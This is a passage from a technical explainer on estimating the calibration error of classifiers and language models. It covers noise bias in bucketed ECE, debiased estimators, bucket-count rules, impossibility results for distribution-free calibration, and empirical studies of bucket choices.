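Chance pushes observed frequencies up about as often as down, but the ECE counts deviations in either direction as error because it uses the absolute gap. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) prove in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that the ECE from a finite sample is, on average, at least as large as the bucketed error with unlimited data. Pooling lowers the estimate and noise raises it, so they conclude that the average ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error.

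If chance deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their average absolute size is √(2/π)σ, or about 0.80σ. In the running example this is about 4.8 points, so chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average gap almost as large as the 5.1 points observed.

For a whole set of n evenly spread predictions in B equal-width buckets, each bucket holds n/B predictions. The average of √(p(1 − p)) from 0 to 1 is π/8. A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore has an expected ECE of about

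√(2/π) · (π/8) · √(B/n) ≈ 0.31 √(B/n)

With 1,000 predictions, the formula gives 0.03 for 10 buckets, 0.04 for 20 and 0.10 for 100. With one prediction per bucket, it gives 0.31, close to the exact value of one third, even though a normal distribution describes the outcomes badly in that case.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster should thus expect an ECE of 0.04 from 1,000 evenly spread predictions in 20 buckets. The expected ECE is much lower when all the predictions share one value near 100 percent. For a calibrated model that states 95 percent 1,000 times, it is about 0.0055, however many buckets the evaluator uses. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the inflation to using the same data both to estimate the observed frequencies and to measure how far the predictions are from them.

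Noise inflates the measured gap most for the best calibrated forecasters. When the real gap in a bucket is much larger than the noise, chance rarely reverses its sign, so upward and downward deviations nearly cancel. With noise of 6 points, the average measured gap is 4.8 points when there is no real gap, 7.0 points when the real gap is 6, and 12.1 points when it is 12. A real difference of 6 points between a perfectly calibrated model and a flawed one therefore appears as only 2.2 points. An evaluator who compares models by their ECE can miss such differences even when all the models answer the same questions.

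When splitting the buckets raises the ECE, it is also hard to tell whether the narrower buckets revealed errors that had cancelled out in the wider ones or just added noise. For 1,000 evenly spread predictions, going from 10 to 20 buckets raises a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected ECE by about 0.013, so noise alone could explain a rise of that size.

### Subtracting the noise

Squared gaps are easier to correct. If the real gap in a bucket is δ and the bucket holds nₖ predictions, the expected squared gap is

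δ² + q(1 − q)/nₖ

Here the noise adds the same amount whether δ is large or small, so an evaluator can estimate that amount and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues take this correction from two meteorological papers of 2012 and call the result the debiased estimator. In the notation used for the ECE, it is

Σₖ (nₖ/n) · [(pₖ − oₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

The second term in the brackets estimates the noise, using the observed frequency oₖ in place of the unknown q. On average, oₖ(1 − oₖ) is only (nₖ − 1)/nₖ times q(1 − q), so the term divides by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ to compensate. This correction is exact on average when all predictions in a bucket have the same value, and very nearly exact when the bucket is narrow. A bucket with a single prediction gives 0/0, so every bucket needs at least two predictions.

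In the running example, the squared gap is 0.051², or 0.0026, and the estimated noise is 0.225 × 0.775 / 39, or 0.0045. Subtracting the noise gives a corrected value of −0.0019. A real squared error cannot be negative, so the bucket shows no sign of miscalibration. If the bucket had held 400 predictions with the same mean and frequency, the estimated noise would have been 0.0004 and the corrected value 0.0022, or a gap of about 4.7 points.

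The evaluator should leave the negative values in the sum because they offset the positive ones for a calibrated forecaster. Replacing them with zero would bring back part of the upward bias.

Without the correction, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions has an expected squared bucketed error of about B/(6n), because the average of p(1 − p) from 0 to 1 is one sixth. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* derives the same figure, with a small adjustment for empty buckets, and shows that the bias is at most B/n for any forecaster. With the correction, the noise in each bucket is centred on zero, so much of it cancels across buckets and the total grows only as √B/n.

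Kumar and colleagues show how the sample needed to estimate the squared error to within half its true value depends on the number of buckets, B. It grows in proportion to B without the correction and to √B with it, apart from logarithmic factors. Using 100 times as many buckets therefore requires about 100 times as much data without the correction, but only about 10 times as much with it. The guarantee requires that no bucket receives much less than an equal share of the predictions. Equal-count buckets roughly ensure this, but equal-width buckets may not.

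The usual ECE has no such simple correction, because the effect of noise on an absolute gap depends on the real gap, which is unknown. Kumar and colleagues suggest a simulation. The evaluator draws a new frequency for each bucket from a normal distribution with mean oₖ and variance oₖ(1 − oₖ)/nₖ, recomputes the ECE, and repeats both steps many times. The average simulated ECE exceeds the original, and the evaluator subtracts this excess from the original.

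They describe the method as a heuristic, though it did better than the plain ECE in their resampling experiments. It removes only part of the bias because the simulation starts from the measured gap, which already contains noise. For a calibrated forecaster, the measured gap has standard deviation σ and the simulated gap has standard deviation √2·σ. On average, the simulated ECE therefore exceeds the original by (√2 − 1) times the original, and subtracting this excess removes about 41 percent of the inflation. With 1,000 evenly spread predictions and 20 buckets, a perfect forecaster's ECE would fall from 0.044 to about 0.026.

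Neither correction recovers errors that cancelled within a bucket. Both estimate the bucketed error that the evaluator would find with unlimited data, and by the triangle inequality, that error is still at most the true calibration error.

### The cube-root rule

More buckets mean less cancellation and more noise. To balance the two, an evaluator needs a limit on how much error can cancel, which requires an assumption about the forecaster. Futami and Fujisawa assume that the real chance is a Lipschitz function of the prediction, meaning there is a constant L such that if two predictions differ by d, the real chances differ by at most L·d. In the earlier example, the chance fell by 7 points as the prediction rose by 3, so L would have to be at least 2.3.

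Take equal-width buckets, each of width 1/B. Within one bucket, the prediction varies by at most 1/B and the real chance by at most L/B. The gap between them therefore varies by at most (1 + L)/B. Cancellation happens only if the gap changes sign in the bucket, and in that case it passes through zero and cannot exceed (1 + L)/B anywhere in the bucket. Pooling therefore lowers the measured error by at most that amount. For the noise, Futami and Fujisawa prove a bound of √(2B ln 2 / n). The expected difference between the ECE and the true calibration error is then at most

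(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

The first term falls as B grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the number of buckets with the smallest total:

B = (2(1 + L)² n / ln 2)^(1/3)

The number of buckets should therefore grow as the cube root of the number of predictions. With eight times as much data, the evaluator can use twice as many buckets, and the bound on the error halves. Equal-count buckets have the same growth rate but a looser bound, because their widths depend on the sample. Futami and Fujisawa add that the bound does not improve if the real chance varies more smoothly than they assume, because treating all predictions in a bucket as equal already shifts them by up to 1/B.

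The formula depends on L, which the evaluator does not know. With 1,000 predictions, it gives 14 buckets if L is 0, 23 if L is 1 and 36 if L is 3. The formula also minimises an upper bound, which can be far above the actual error. For L = 1 and 23 buckets, the bound is about 0.27, more than three times GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.082 on 1,000 MMLU questions. Replacing the noise bound with the noise a perfect forecaster would have, 0.31√(B/n), raises the number of buckets from 23 to 55.

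All these bucket counts grow as the cube root of n, so an evaluator can use the rule to adjust the number of buckets as the sample grows, but not to choose the initial number. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa use the cube root of n, rounded down, which gives 10 buckets for 1,000 predictions. They acknowledge that this choice is optimal only for the upper bound.

Hanada and Futami get the same rate by assuming a limit on how quickly the gap varies, rather than on how quickly the real chance varies. The choice of assumption matters for well calibrated forecasters. Under perfect calibration, the real chance rises one for one with the prediction, so L is 1 and the first bound allows for cancellation of up to 2/B. But the gap is zero everywhere, so nothing can cancel, and a single bucket would minimise the noise. To choose a single bucket for this reason, an evaluator would need to know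 beforehand that the forecaster was calibrated.

### How extra buckets weaken a calibration test

The cube-root rule is meant for estimating the size of the calibration error. An evaluator may only want to test whether the error is at least a certain size. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) works out how many buckets such a test can use.

His analysis concerns forecasts of continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than yes-or-no events. The forecaster gives a probability for every range of temperatures. Once the temperature is known, the evaluator looks up the forecast probability of that temperature or a lower one. If the forecaster is calibrated, the values from n forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each of N equal-width buckets should receive about n/N of them. The test checks whether the counts are too uneven.

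Let ε be the sum over all buckets of the absolute difference between a bucket's real share and 1/N. When the error is small, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is about

u = nε² / √(2N)

The best possible test has a risk of about 2Φ(−u/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Risk here is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing the hardest error of size ε to detect. It is 0.32 when u is 2 and 0.05 when u is 4. For a given ε, using four times as many buckets halves u. Solving for N gives the largest number of buckets that keeps the risk at or below a target R:

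N = n²ε⁴ / (8z²), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)

Kipnis applies this to 5,000 outcomes from a forecaster whose error oscillates 50 times across the scale, with ε = 0.127. For a target risk of 0.1, the maximum is 303 buckets. With 10, 25 or 50 equal-width buckets, every bucket contains a whole number of cycles, so the error cancels. With 303 buckets, each cycle spans about six buckets, and about 96 percent of the error remains visible. With 1,212 buckets, u would fall from 3.3 to 1.6 and the risk would rise to about 0.41.

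Kipnis recommends the finest buckets that still give the test the desired power. To follow this advice, the evaluator must first choose ε, the smallest error worth detecting. The maximum number of buckets scales with the fourth power of ε, so halving ε to 0.064 reduces it from 303 to 18. That is too few to resolve 50 cycles, so 5,000 outcomes would not be enough to detect the weaker oscillation with the same guarantee.

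The maximum number of buckets in the test grows with the square of the sample size, so doubling the data allows four times as many, compared with only 26 percent more under the cube-root rule. One reason is that Kipnis's test, like the debiased estimator, subtracts the expected noise from each squared deviation. The remaining noise partly cancels across buckets, so it grows much more slowly as buckets are added.

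Extra buckets also weaken the test for yes-or-no events, although the figure of 303 does not apply to them. By the same normal approximation as before, the debiased squared error of a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(B/15)/n. A forecaster who is wrong by 5 points in every bucket has a squared error of 0.0025. With 1,000 predictions, that is 3.1 standard deviations above zero with 10 buckets, 2.2 with 20 and only 1.0 with 100. An evaluator using 100 buckets would usually fail to distinguish this forecaster from a calibrated one.

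## Why unrepeated values cannot be tested without assumptions

The cube-root rule holds only if the real chance of an event changes gradually as the prediction changes. More data does not remove the need for such an assumption, because when predictions never repeat, the data from a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look exactly like the data from a badly miscalibrated one.

### Two worlds with the same data

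Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly between 15 and 20 percent, and that the outcomes could arise in two ways. In the chance world, each event happens with its predicted probability. In the fixed world, all events with the same prediction have the same outcome, so events predicted at 17.12 percent might always happen and events predicted at 17.13 percent might never happen. A random draw decided each of these outcomes in advance, with a prediction of p getting a "yes" with probability p.

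An evaluator who sees each value at most once cannot tell the two worlds apart, because in both, the outcome at a new value p is "yes" with probability p, whatever happened at other values. But the true calibration error is zero in the chance world and about 0.29 in the fixed world. In the fixed world, the real chance at each value is 0 or 1, so the average error at p is 2p(1 − p). A perfect forecaster in the chance world has the same average gap between its forecast and a single outcome, but that gap is entirely noise.

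With wide buckets, the ECE is near zero in both worlds, because about 17.5 percent of the values in the range have a "yes". With one prediction per bucket, it is about 0.29 in both. Wide buckets therefore give the correct error for the chance world, and single-prediction buckets give it for the fixed world. No estimator can be correct for both, because both worlds produce the same data.

Only repeated values can distinguish the two worlds. Predictions stored as 32-bit numbers can take about 3.4 million values between 15 and 20 percent. If the model uses these values evenly, 200 predictions have less than a 1 percent chance of containing a repeat, but 8,200 predictions contain about ten repeated pairs. In the fixed world, two outcomes at the same value always match. In the chance world, they differ with probability 0.29, so all ten pairs would match only about 3 percent of the time. With 64-bit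 numbers, the same check would take about 190 million predictions.

### The impossibility theorem

*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) turns this argument into a theorem about recalibration. A recalibration method uses n past outcomes to learn a rule that replaces each of a model's scores with a better probability. Histogram binning is one such method. Other methods learn an injective rule, which means that different scores remain different after recalibration. These include Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes, and temperature scaling, which divides the inputs of the softmax by a constant.

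The theorem states that no injective recalibration method can be distribution-free asymptotically calibrated. A corrected forecast h is (ε, α)-calibrated if

|P(Y = 1 | h) − h| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − α. "Distribution-free" means that this holds for every original model and every distribution of cases and outcomes. "Asymptotically" means that, for some α below 0.5, ε shrinks to zero as n grows.

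The proof assumes that such a method exists and derives a contradiction. If h is within ε of the real chance with probability at least 1 − α, then the interval from h − ε to h + ε is a 1 − α confidence interval for the real chance. Because the method keeps distinct scores distinct, knowing h is equivalent to knowing the original score f, so the interval also covers P(Y = 1 | f).

The next step starts with any distribution in which scores never repeat and draws from it a long list of m scores with their outcomes. All further data are drawn at random from that list. Each score on the list has one outcome, so the real chance given the score equals that outcome, 0 or 1. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including random draws from the list, so the interval must contain the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If m is much larger than n, the draws almost never pick the same entry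 twice, and the data look like draws from the original distribution. The interval must then contain the outcome with that probability under the original distribution too.

Finally, suppose every event in the original distribution has a chance of 0.5. The interval contains 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and the same is true of the outcome, so it contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α. When it does, it is at least 0.5 wide, because the outcome is 0 or 1. Its average width is therefore at least 0.5 − α, however large n is. Since the width is 2ε, ε can never fall below 0.2 when α = 0.1, but the guarantee requires ε to shrink to zero as n grows.

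The middle step builds on Barber (2020), who asked in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* how short a guaranteed interval for an event's chance can be. If every event has the same chance t, and α is less than t and t is at most 0.5, Barber's lower bound on the average length is 1 − α/(2t). For a 90 percent interval (α = 0.1) and a chance of 17.5 percent, that is 0.71. The bound applies even when the data come from a simple distribution, because a method that must be valid for every distribution has to give wide intervals for the simple ones too.

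Measuring calibration faces the same obstacle as correcting it. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) explain that no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true calibration error for every forecaster and distribution. They also prove that any procedure that uses n outcomes to guarantee a low true error must usually return a forecaster that draws most of its predictions from a set of at most n² values. The n² bound matches the example above, where repeats became common once n² was several times the number of available values.

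This version does not require the scores to fill a whole interval, so it also covers language models, whose possible prompts are countable. But its constants are loose. For events with a chance near 17.5 percent, it restricts where half of the predictions fall only if the guaranteed error and the failure rate add up to less than about 0.013.

### What histogram binning can guarantee

The theorem doesn't apply to histogram binning, because binning replaces every score in a bucket with the same number. The relevant real chance is then the share of cases in the whole bucket where the event happens. That share is about 17.5 percent in both worlds, and an ordinary sample can estimate it. If an evaluator replaces every prediction in the fixed world with 17.5 percent, the true calibration error falls from 0.29 to almost zero. This happens because the predictions no longer distinguish between cases,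 not because the evaluator has discovered any of the fixed outcomes.

For B buckets fixed in advance, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the real share of events πₖ in every bucket satisfies

|πₖ − oₖ| ≤ √(2oₖ(1 − oₖ) ln(3B/α) / nₖ) + 3 ln(3B/α) / nₖ

In the running example, the bucket holds 40 predictions with an observed frequency of 22.5 percent. With 20 buckets and α = 0.1, the guaranteed margin is 72 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. The margin would be 12 points with 400 predictions in the bucket and about 3 points with 4,000.

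Equal-count buckets complicate the proof because their boundaries depend on the data. The 2020 paper sets aside part of the data to choose the boundaries. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that this is unnecessary. Once the scores at the boundaries are known, the other scores in a bucket behave like fresh independent draws from that range. An evaluator who leaves the boundary predictions out of the averages can therefore use the rest twice, to place the boundaries and to estimate the frequencies. With probability at least 1 − α, every corrected value is then within

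ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))

of its real chance, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down.

For ten buckets, α = 0.1 and a margin of 10 points, about 2,900 outcomes are enough for the guarantee to hold for all the buckets at once. About 1,500 are enough if it only has to hold for a randomly chosen new case. The older proof required 17,500 for that weaker guarantee. On a set of credit defaults, Gupta and Ramdas reached the same accuracy with 500 outcomes, or 1,000 when they split the data.

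They suggest 5 buckets for 1,000 outcomes, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and call the choice subjective. These bucket counts are low because the margin must hold for any distribution. With 20 buckets and 1,000 outcomes, the formula guarantees only a margin of 25 percentage points.

A method without a guarantee can still work well. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, recalibrated three image classifiers on 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard set with 100 classes, and tested them on 8,000 others. They found significant miscalibration in all three after histogram binning, but in none after Platt scaling. The comparison isn't quite even, because they tested the binned forecasts value by value, which is possible only when values repeat. Under the impossibility theorem, Platt scaling must fail for some distribution, but not necessarily for the one these photographs come from.

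### Smooth and rising frequencies

An evaluator who is willing to rule out the fixed world can learn about one prediction from its neighbours, but it is not enough to assume that the real chance is a continuous function of the prediction. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any sample size, a continuous curve can oscillate too fast to be detected. For a calibration error of 0.1, any test with a false-alarm rate of α has a worst-case chance of detection no higher than α, which the evaluator could match by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random with probability α.

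Miscalibration can be detected if there is a limit on how quickly the gap between the real chance and the prediction can vary. Lee and colleagues express this limit with a smoothness parameter s. The table applies their formulas to yes-or-no events, where d is the distance between two predictions and L is a constant.

| Assumed limit | Smallest detectable error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it | Buckets for 1,000 predictions |
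|---|---|---|---|
| Gap changes by at most L√d (s = 0.5) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much | 100 |
| Gap changes by at most L·d (s = 1) | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much | 15 |
| Slope of the gap changes by at most L·d (s = 2) | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times as much | 4 |

Assuming too much smoothness doesn't change the test's false-alarm rate, so a finding of miscalibration doesn't depend on the assumption. But the test may then miss real miscalibration, so a result that finds none is reliable only if the smoothness assumption holds.

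Another option is to assume that the real chance never falls as the prediction rises. If each value also had a fixed outcome, the outcomes could switch only once, from "no" to "yes". For 17.5 percent of the events to happen, the switch would have to occur at a prediction of about 19.1 percent. Splitting the bucket in half would reveal this switch, because the observed frequency would be 0 percent in the lower half and 35 percent in the upper half.

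The assumption that real frequencies rise with the prediction also limits cancellation, and it doesn't require an unknown constant such as L. Over the whole scale, the prediction rises by 1 and the real chance by at most 1, so the variation in the gap between them within buckets adds up to at most 2. Each of B equal-count buckets has a weight of 1/B, so pooling understates the true calibration error by at most 2/B, which is 10 percentage points with 20 buckets and 2 with 100. More buckets again mean more noise, and a forecaster's real frequencies may not always rise with the prediction. Most methods that pool without fixed buckets rely on either smoothness or a rising frequency.

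### Is the fixed world realistic for a language model?

In many benchmarks, the questions and their correct answers are fixed. A model that always gives its most probable answer will produce the same token probability each time it sees a question, and will be either always right or always wrong on that question. If no two questions share a token probability, each probability has only one possible outcome. On the 872 film reviews that Merdjanovska and colleagues used, the chance of a correct label given the exact token probability is then 0 or 1 for nearly every value. Lee and colleagues add that larger networks can represent more complicated functions, which makes it harder to rule out that this chance oscillates rapidly as the token probability changes.

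But evaluators usually want to know how a model will do on new questions. The fixed world would matter there only if a new question with a token probability of 0.1712 had to have the same outcome as an unrelated old question with the same value. The later digits of a token probability depend on incidental wording, such as the colour names in Lovering and colleagues' marble prompts. If wording shifts the probability by half a percentage point either way, regardless of whether the answer is right, the real chance of a right answer at each exact value is an average over many questions from that range, so it changes gradually from one value to the next.

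An evaluator can impose this smoothness by adding a random amount of up to 0.01 percentage points to each prediction. In the fixed world, this breaks the link between values and outcomes, and the true calibration error falls from 0.29 to almost zero. An error that such a small change removes probably doesn't matter to users.

Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which tiny differences between predictions matter to a user. Suppose a calibrated forecaster who says 75 percent for every event switches to slightly less than 75 percent for the events that will happen and slightly more for the others. The true calibration error rises from 0 to at least 0.375, and anyone who acts only on predictions of 75 percent or more will act on all the events that don't happen and none of those that do. The example requires that the tiny differences carry information about the outcomes, but in the wrong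 direction, and that the user's threshold fall between the two values.

Some measures are defined so that such fine patterns barely affect them. The smooth calibration error, set out in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), is the largest average of w(f)·(Y − f) over bounded weights w that change only gradually with the prediction f. In the fixed world, the weights would have to flip from one predicted value to the next to pick out the errors, so the smooth error is close to zero. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that removing the requirement of gradual change turns this measure into the true calibration error. With that requirement, an evaluator can test calibration from a finite sample, and *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives algorithms for doing so.

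So an outcome that flips at every value is not a serious worry for token probabilities on new questions. Slower swings, a point or two wide, are harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues sketch an argument that the real frequencies of an image classifier should vary smoothly, but it assumes well-behaved boundaries between classes, an assumption they call essentially unverifiable. It also requires inputs that can vary continuously, which pixel brightness nearly does but text does not.

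The assumption that nearby values have similar accuracy is least justified for stated confidence, since a model may write 95 out of habit and 93 only in unusual cases. But the assumption is also least necessary there, because an evaluator can check the common values directly and needs it only for the rare values between them.

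## Experiments that vary the number and placement of buckets

Theoretical bounds cover the worst possible forecaster, and a real forecaster's calibration error may be much easier to measure. Testing how far bucketed estimates are from the true calibration error requires knowing the true error, which nobody knows for a real model. Some researchers have therefore simulated forecasters, using formulas to set the true probabilities of the outcomes. Others have taken real predictions, changed the buckets and measured how much the estimated error changed.

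### Simulated classifiers with a known error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, built artificial forecasters to resemble ten real neural networks that classify images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, three standard collections of labelled images. For each network, the researchers fitted one curve for how often it gives each confidence and another for how often it is right at each confidence. The first curve is a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The second comes from a small set of regression formulas in which accuracy always rises with confidence.

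Together the two curves determine the true calibration error, which can be computed by numerical integration. For each setting, Roelofs and colleagues then drew 1,000 artificial data sets, measured the bucketed error in each, and subtracted the true error from the average to get the bias. They used the square root of the average squared gap instead of the average gap, so their errors are higher than the ECE would be.

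The bias can be positive or negative. For each sample size, some number of buckets minimizes the bias, and that number grows with the sample size. The bias is largest for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The earlier formula for the expected squared error, B/(6n), approximates this bias when the predictions are evenly spread. The table shows the square root of B/(6n), in percentage points.

| Predictions | 5 buckets | 15 buckets | 50 buckets |
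|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

The value for 5,000 predictions and 15 buckets agrees with the simulations, in which a perfectly calibrated model could still show an error of 2 points. With 200 predictions, Roelofs and colleagues found that a measured error of 12 points could mean a true error of 5 or 8 points, depending on how the confidences were distributed. The formula accounts for the 5-point error. Squared noise adds to squared error, so a true error of 5 points and noise of 11.2 points give a measured error of √(5² + 11.2²), or about 12 points.

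They also tested how often an evaluator would detect miscalibration, allowing a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points. Some methods train a network to reduce a calibration error estimated from 128 examples at a time, a practice Roelofs and colleagues call potentially flawed. With 15 buckets and evenly spread predictions, noise alone would produce an estimated error of about 14 points on such a batch.

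These results depend on how well the fitted curves describe real classifiers. Roelofs and colleagues tested this by comparing the bucketed error on the real data with its average in the simulations. For the ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-10, the error was 6.7 points on the real data and 8.4 in the simulations. For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, it was 23.1 and 19.7. The paper calls these values relatively close, but the differences are as large as some of the biases it measures. The curves are also smooth and always rising, so the simulations leave out errors that swing back and forth within a bucket. They therefore cannot show how often such errors cancel in real models, though they can measure the effects of noise and of unevenly spread confidences.

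### Why equal-count buckets did better

Equal-count buckets had less bias than equal-width ones overall. The fitted curves for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 help explain why. With 15 equal-width buckets, the top one covers predictions above 93.3 percent and holds about 93 percent of all predictions, so the other 14 share the remaining 7 percent. If the buckets have equal counts instead, the lowest one covers the scale from 0 to about 93 percent, and the other 14 divide up the range above that, where most predictions fall.

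The detail matters in the crowded part because accuracy changes quickly there. According to the fitted curve, the network is right about 68 percent of the time at a confidence of 95 percent, and about 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. The top equal-width bucket averages these gaps of 27 and 10 points with many smaller ones. Averaging gaps that differ before squaring them always lowers the result. Integrating the curves gives a true error of about 10.7 points. With unlimited data, the measured error would be about 8.1 points with 15 equal-width buckets and about 10.5 with 15 equal-count buckets.

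Equal-width buckets also pick up more noise. A bucket's weight in the total is nₖ/n and the variance of its observed frequency is q(1 − q)/nₖ, so it adds q(1 − q)/n to the expected squared error however many predictions it holds. A bucket with three predictions and an accuracy q near 50 percent adds about 0.25/n, while the top bucket, with thousands of predictions and an accuracy near 95 percent, adds only about 0.05/n. Most of the noise in equal-width buckets therefore comes from the part of the scale where the model makes few predictions.

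Roelofs and colleagues were surprised to find that the bias of the equal-width error on CIFAR-10 grew with the sample size. They suggest that a larger sample puts a few predictions into the nearly empty lower buckets, whose frequencies are unreliable. The fitted curves point to a simpler explanation. With 200 predictions, noise adds roughly as much to the squared error as pooling removes, so the measured error happens to be close to the true one. With more data, the noise shrinks and the measured error settles at about 8 points, below the true error of almost 11.

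### Adding buckets while the frequencies keep rising

The best number of buckets depends on the unknown curves, so Roelofs and colleagues proposed a rule that chooses the number from the data. The evaluator starts with two buckets and adds one at a time, redrawing the boundaries each time, until the observed frequency in some bucket is lower than in the bucket before it. The evaluator then returns to the previous number of buckets and reports the calibration error for that number.

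Suppose an evaluator divides the predictions into equal-count buckets. With two buckets, the observed frequencies are 32 and 68 percent; with three, they are 22, 48 and 80 percent; and with four, they are 15, 49, 45 and 91 percent. Because the frequency falls from 49 to 45 percent with four buckets, the evaluator stops and reports the error with three.

The rule treats any fall in accuracy as confidence rises as noise. Roelofs and colleagues justify this by arguing that a classifier trained to maximise the likelihood of its data should, with unlimited data, be right more often when it is more confident. If a model's real accuracy does drop somewhere on the scale, the rule stops early and may hide the flaw the evaluator is looking for.

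With equal-count buckets, the rule's bias was similar to or smaller than that of every alternative they tried, and consistently smaller in small samples. The alternative that came closest was the noise-corrected estimator with 15 buckets. The rule did not improve results with equal-width buckets, and they advise against that combination.

The rule does worst on perfectly calibrated forecasters, for whom four buckets or fewer would be best. It picks more than that because it depends on how steeply accuracy rises, not on how far accuracy is from the prediction. With 1,000 evenly spread predictions from a calibrated forecaster, the real frequencies of ten buckets rise in steps of 10 points, and the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of at most about 7 points. Falls in accuracy from one bucket to the next are therefore uncommon until there are about ten buckets. The rule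 would stop at about the same number for a forecaster whose events happen 5 points more often than predicted, because the steps are the same size, even though this forecaster is miscalibrated.

With B buckets and n predictions, the step between neighbouring buckets is about 1/B and the noise is proportional to √(B/n). The two are similar in size when B³ is proportional to n, so the number of buckets in the sweep's result grows roughly as the cube root of n. Futami and Fujisawa derived the same growth rate from their bound.

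The choice of estimator can change which correction for a network looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three corrections on each of the ten real networks: histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases to the outcomes. The sweep and the usual error with 15 equal-width buckets gave different best corrections for 30 percent of the networks. With a tenth of the data, the results differed in 22 percent of cases. Each correction changes the distribution of confidences, which changes the bias, so the bias does not cancel when corrections are compared.

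Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used the sweep for every calibration measurement on 30 open language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models' confidences come from the output layer, so ties should be rare, but the simulations that support the sweep covered only image classifiers. One of the datasets has 421 questions, and even with 500, Roelofs and colleagues could detect only errors above 10 points. Moore and colleagues also report that training models to follow instructions makes their calibration worse. This training changes the distribution of confidences, so measurement bias could explain some of the difference, but not all of a large one.

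### More buckets on real image classifiers

A year before these simulations, Kumar and colleagues varied the buckets on real predictions. They started with a VGG16 network that labels 64.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. They used 20,000 images to correct its confidences with Platt scaling, 5,000 to set the boundaries of equal-count buckets, and another 25,000 to measure the remaining error, again as the square root of the average squared gap.

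With 15 buckets the error was about 0.02, and with more buckets it was at least twice as high. The researchers concluded that earlier papers had reported errors that were too low. The ECE on ImageNet also rose with the number of buckets, whether the buckets had equal counts or equal widths. On CIFAR-10, the squared-gap error rose as well, but the result for the ECE was inconclusive. The CIFAR-10 measurement used only 8,000 images and a network with 93.1 percent accuracy, so the error was small and the margins of error were wide.

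Some of the rise on ImageNet could be noise. For B buckets and n predictions, the noise in the squared error is at most B/(4n), because q(1 − q) is never more than 0.25. With 25,000 predictions and 100 buckets, noise could raise an error of 0.02 to as much as 0.037. Kumar and colleagues found the rise statistically significant by resampling the data, but resampling measures how much an estimate varies and doesn't show whether it is too high on average. If they left the noise in, a doubling of the error would be weak evidence that narrower buckets had revealed errors that cancelled out in wider ones.

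They gave a more decisive argument by constructing a forecaster whose true error is at least 0.49 but goes undetected with a fixed set of buckets. They choose the outcomes after the buckets are set, so an evaluator who then cut each bucket in half would detect nearly all of the error. No single forecaster's error goes undetected with every set of buckets, but for each set, however fine, there is a forecaster whose error does. Adding buckets therefore never guarantees that the evaluator will detect the error.

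Kumar and colleagues also tested the noise correction on real data. They set aside 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, drew smaller samples from them 1,000 times, and compared each sample's estimated calibration error with the error measured on all 7,000. With 100 buckets, the corrected estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones. With 10 buckets, it was not clear which did better, though the correction avoided very bad estimates. Because the reference value is also a bucketed error, the experiment tests how well the correction removes noise but doesn't test for cancellation within buckets.

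The results match their theory of sample sizes. The theory also implies that halving the bucketed error quadruples the data needed with either estimator, so checking a well calibrated model still requires many samples.

The noise correction also affects which model an evaluator would accept. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Kumar and colleagues looked for a recalibrated model with a calibration error below 0.015. With the noise-corrected estimator, they could be confident that a model with 100 buckets met the limit. They could accept only 15 buckets with the plain estimator, and the mean squared error of that model's forecasts was 13 percent higher.

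The number of buckets matters in the same way when they are used to correct a model. With histogram binning, each added bucket makes the corrected values noisier. Kumar and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to the outcomes, then replace each prediction with the curve's average value in its bucket. This average is far less noisy than the average outcome, because the curve's values in a bucket from 15 to 20 percent might differ by only a few points, while the outcomes are all 0 or 1. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for the correction and 100 buckets per class, their method had 35 percent lower error than histogram binning. In synthetic tests, the squared error of histogram binning rose almost in proportion to the number of buckets, while the squared error of their method barely changed.

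### Equal-count buckets and tied confidences

Recent studies of language models have recalculated the calibration error of real answers using different buckets. Because the true error is unknown, these studies cannot determine which result is right, but they show when a conclusion depends on the choice of buckets.

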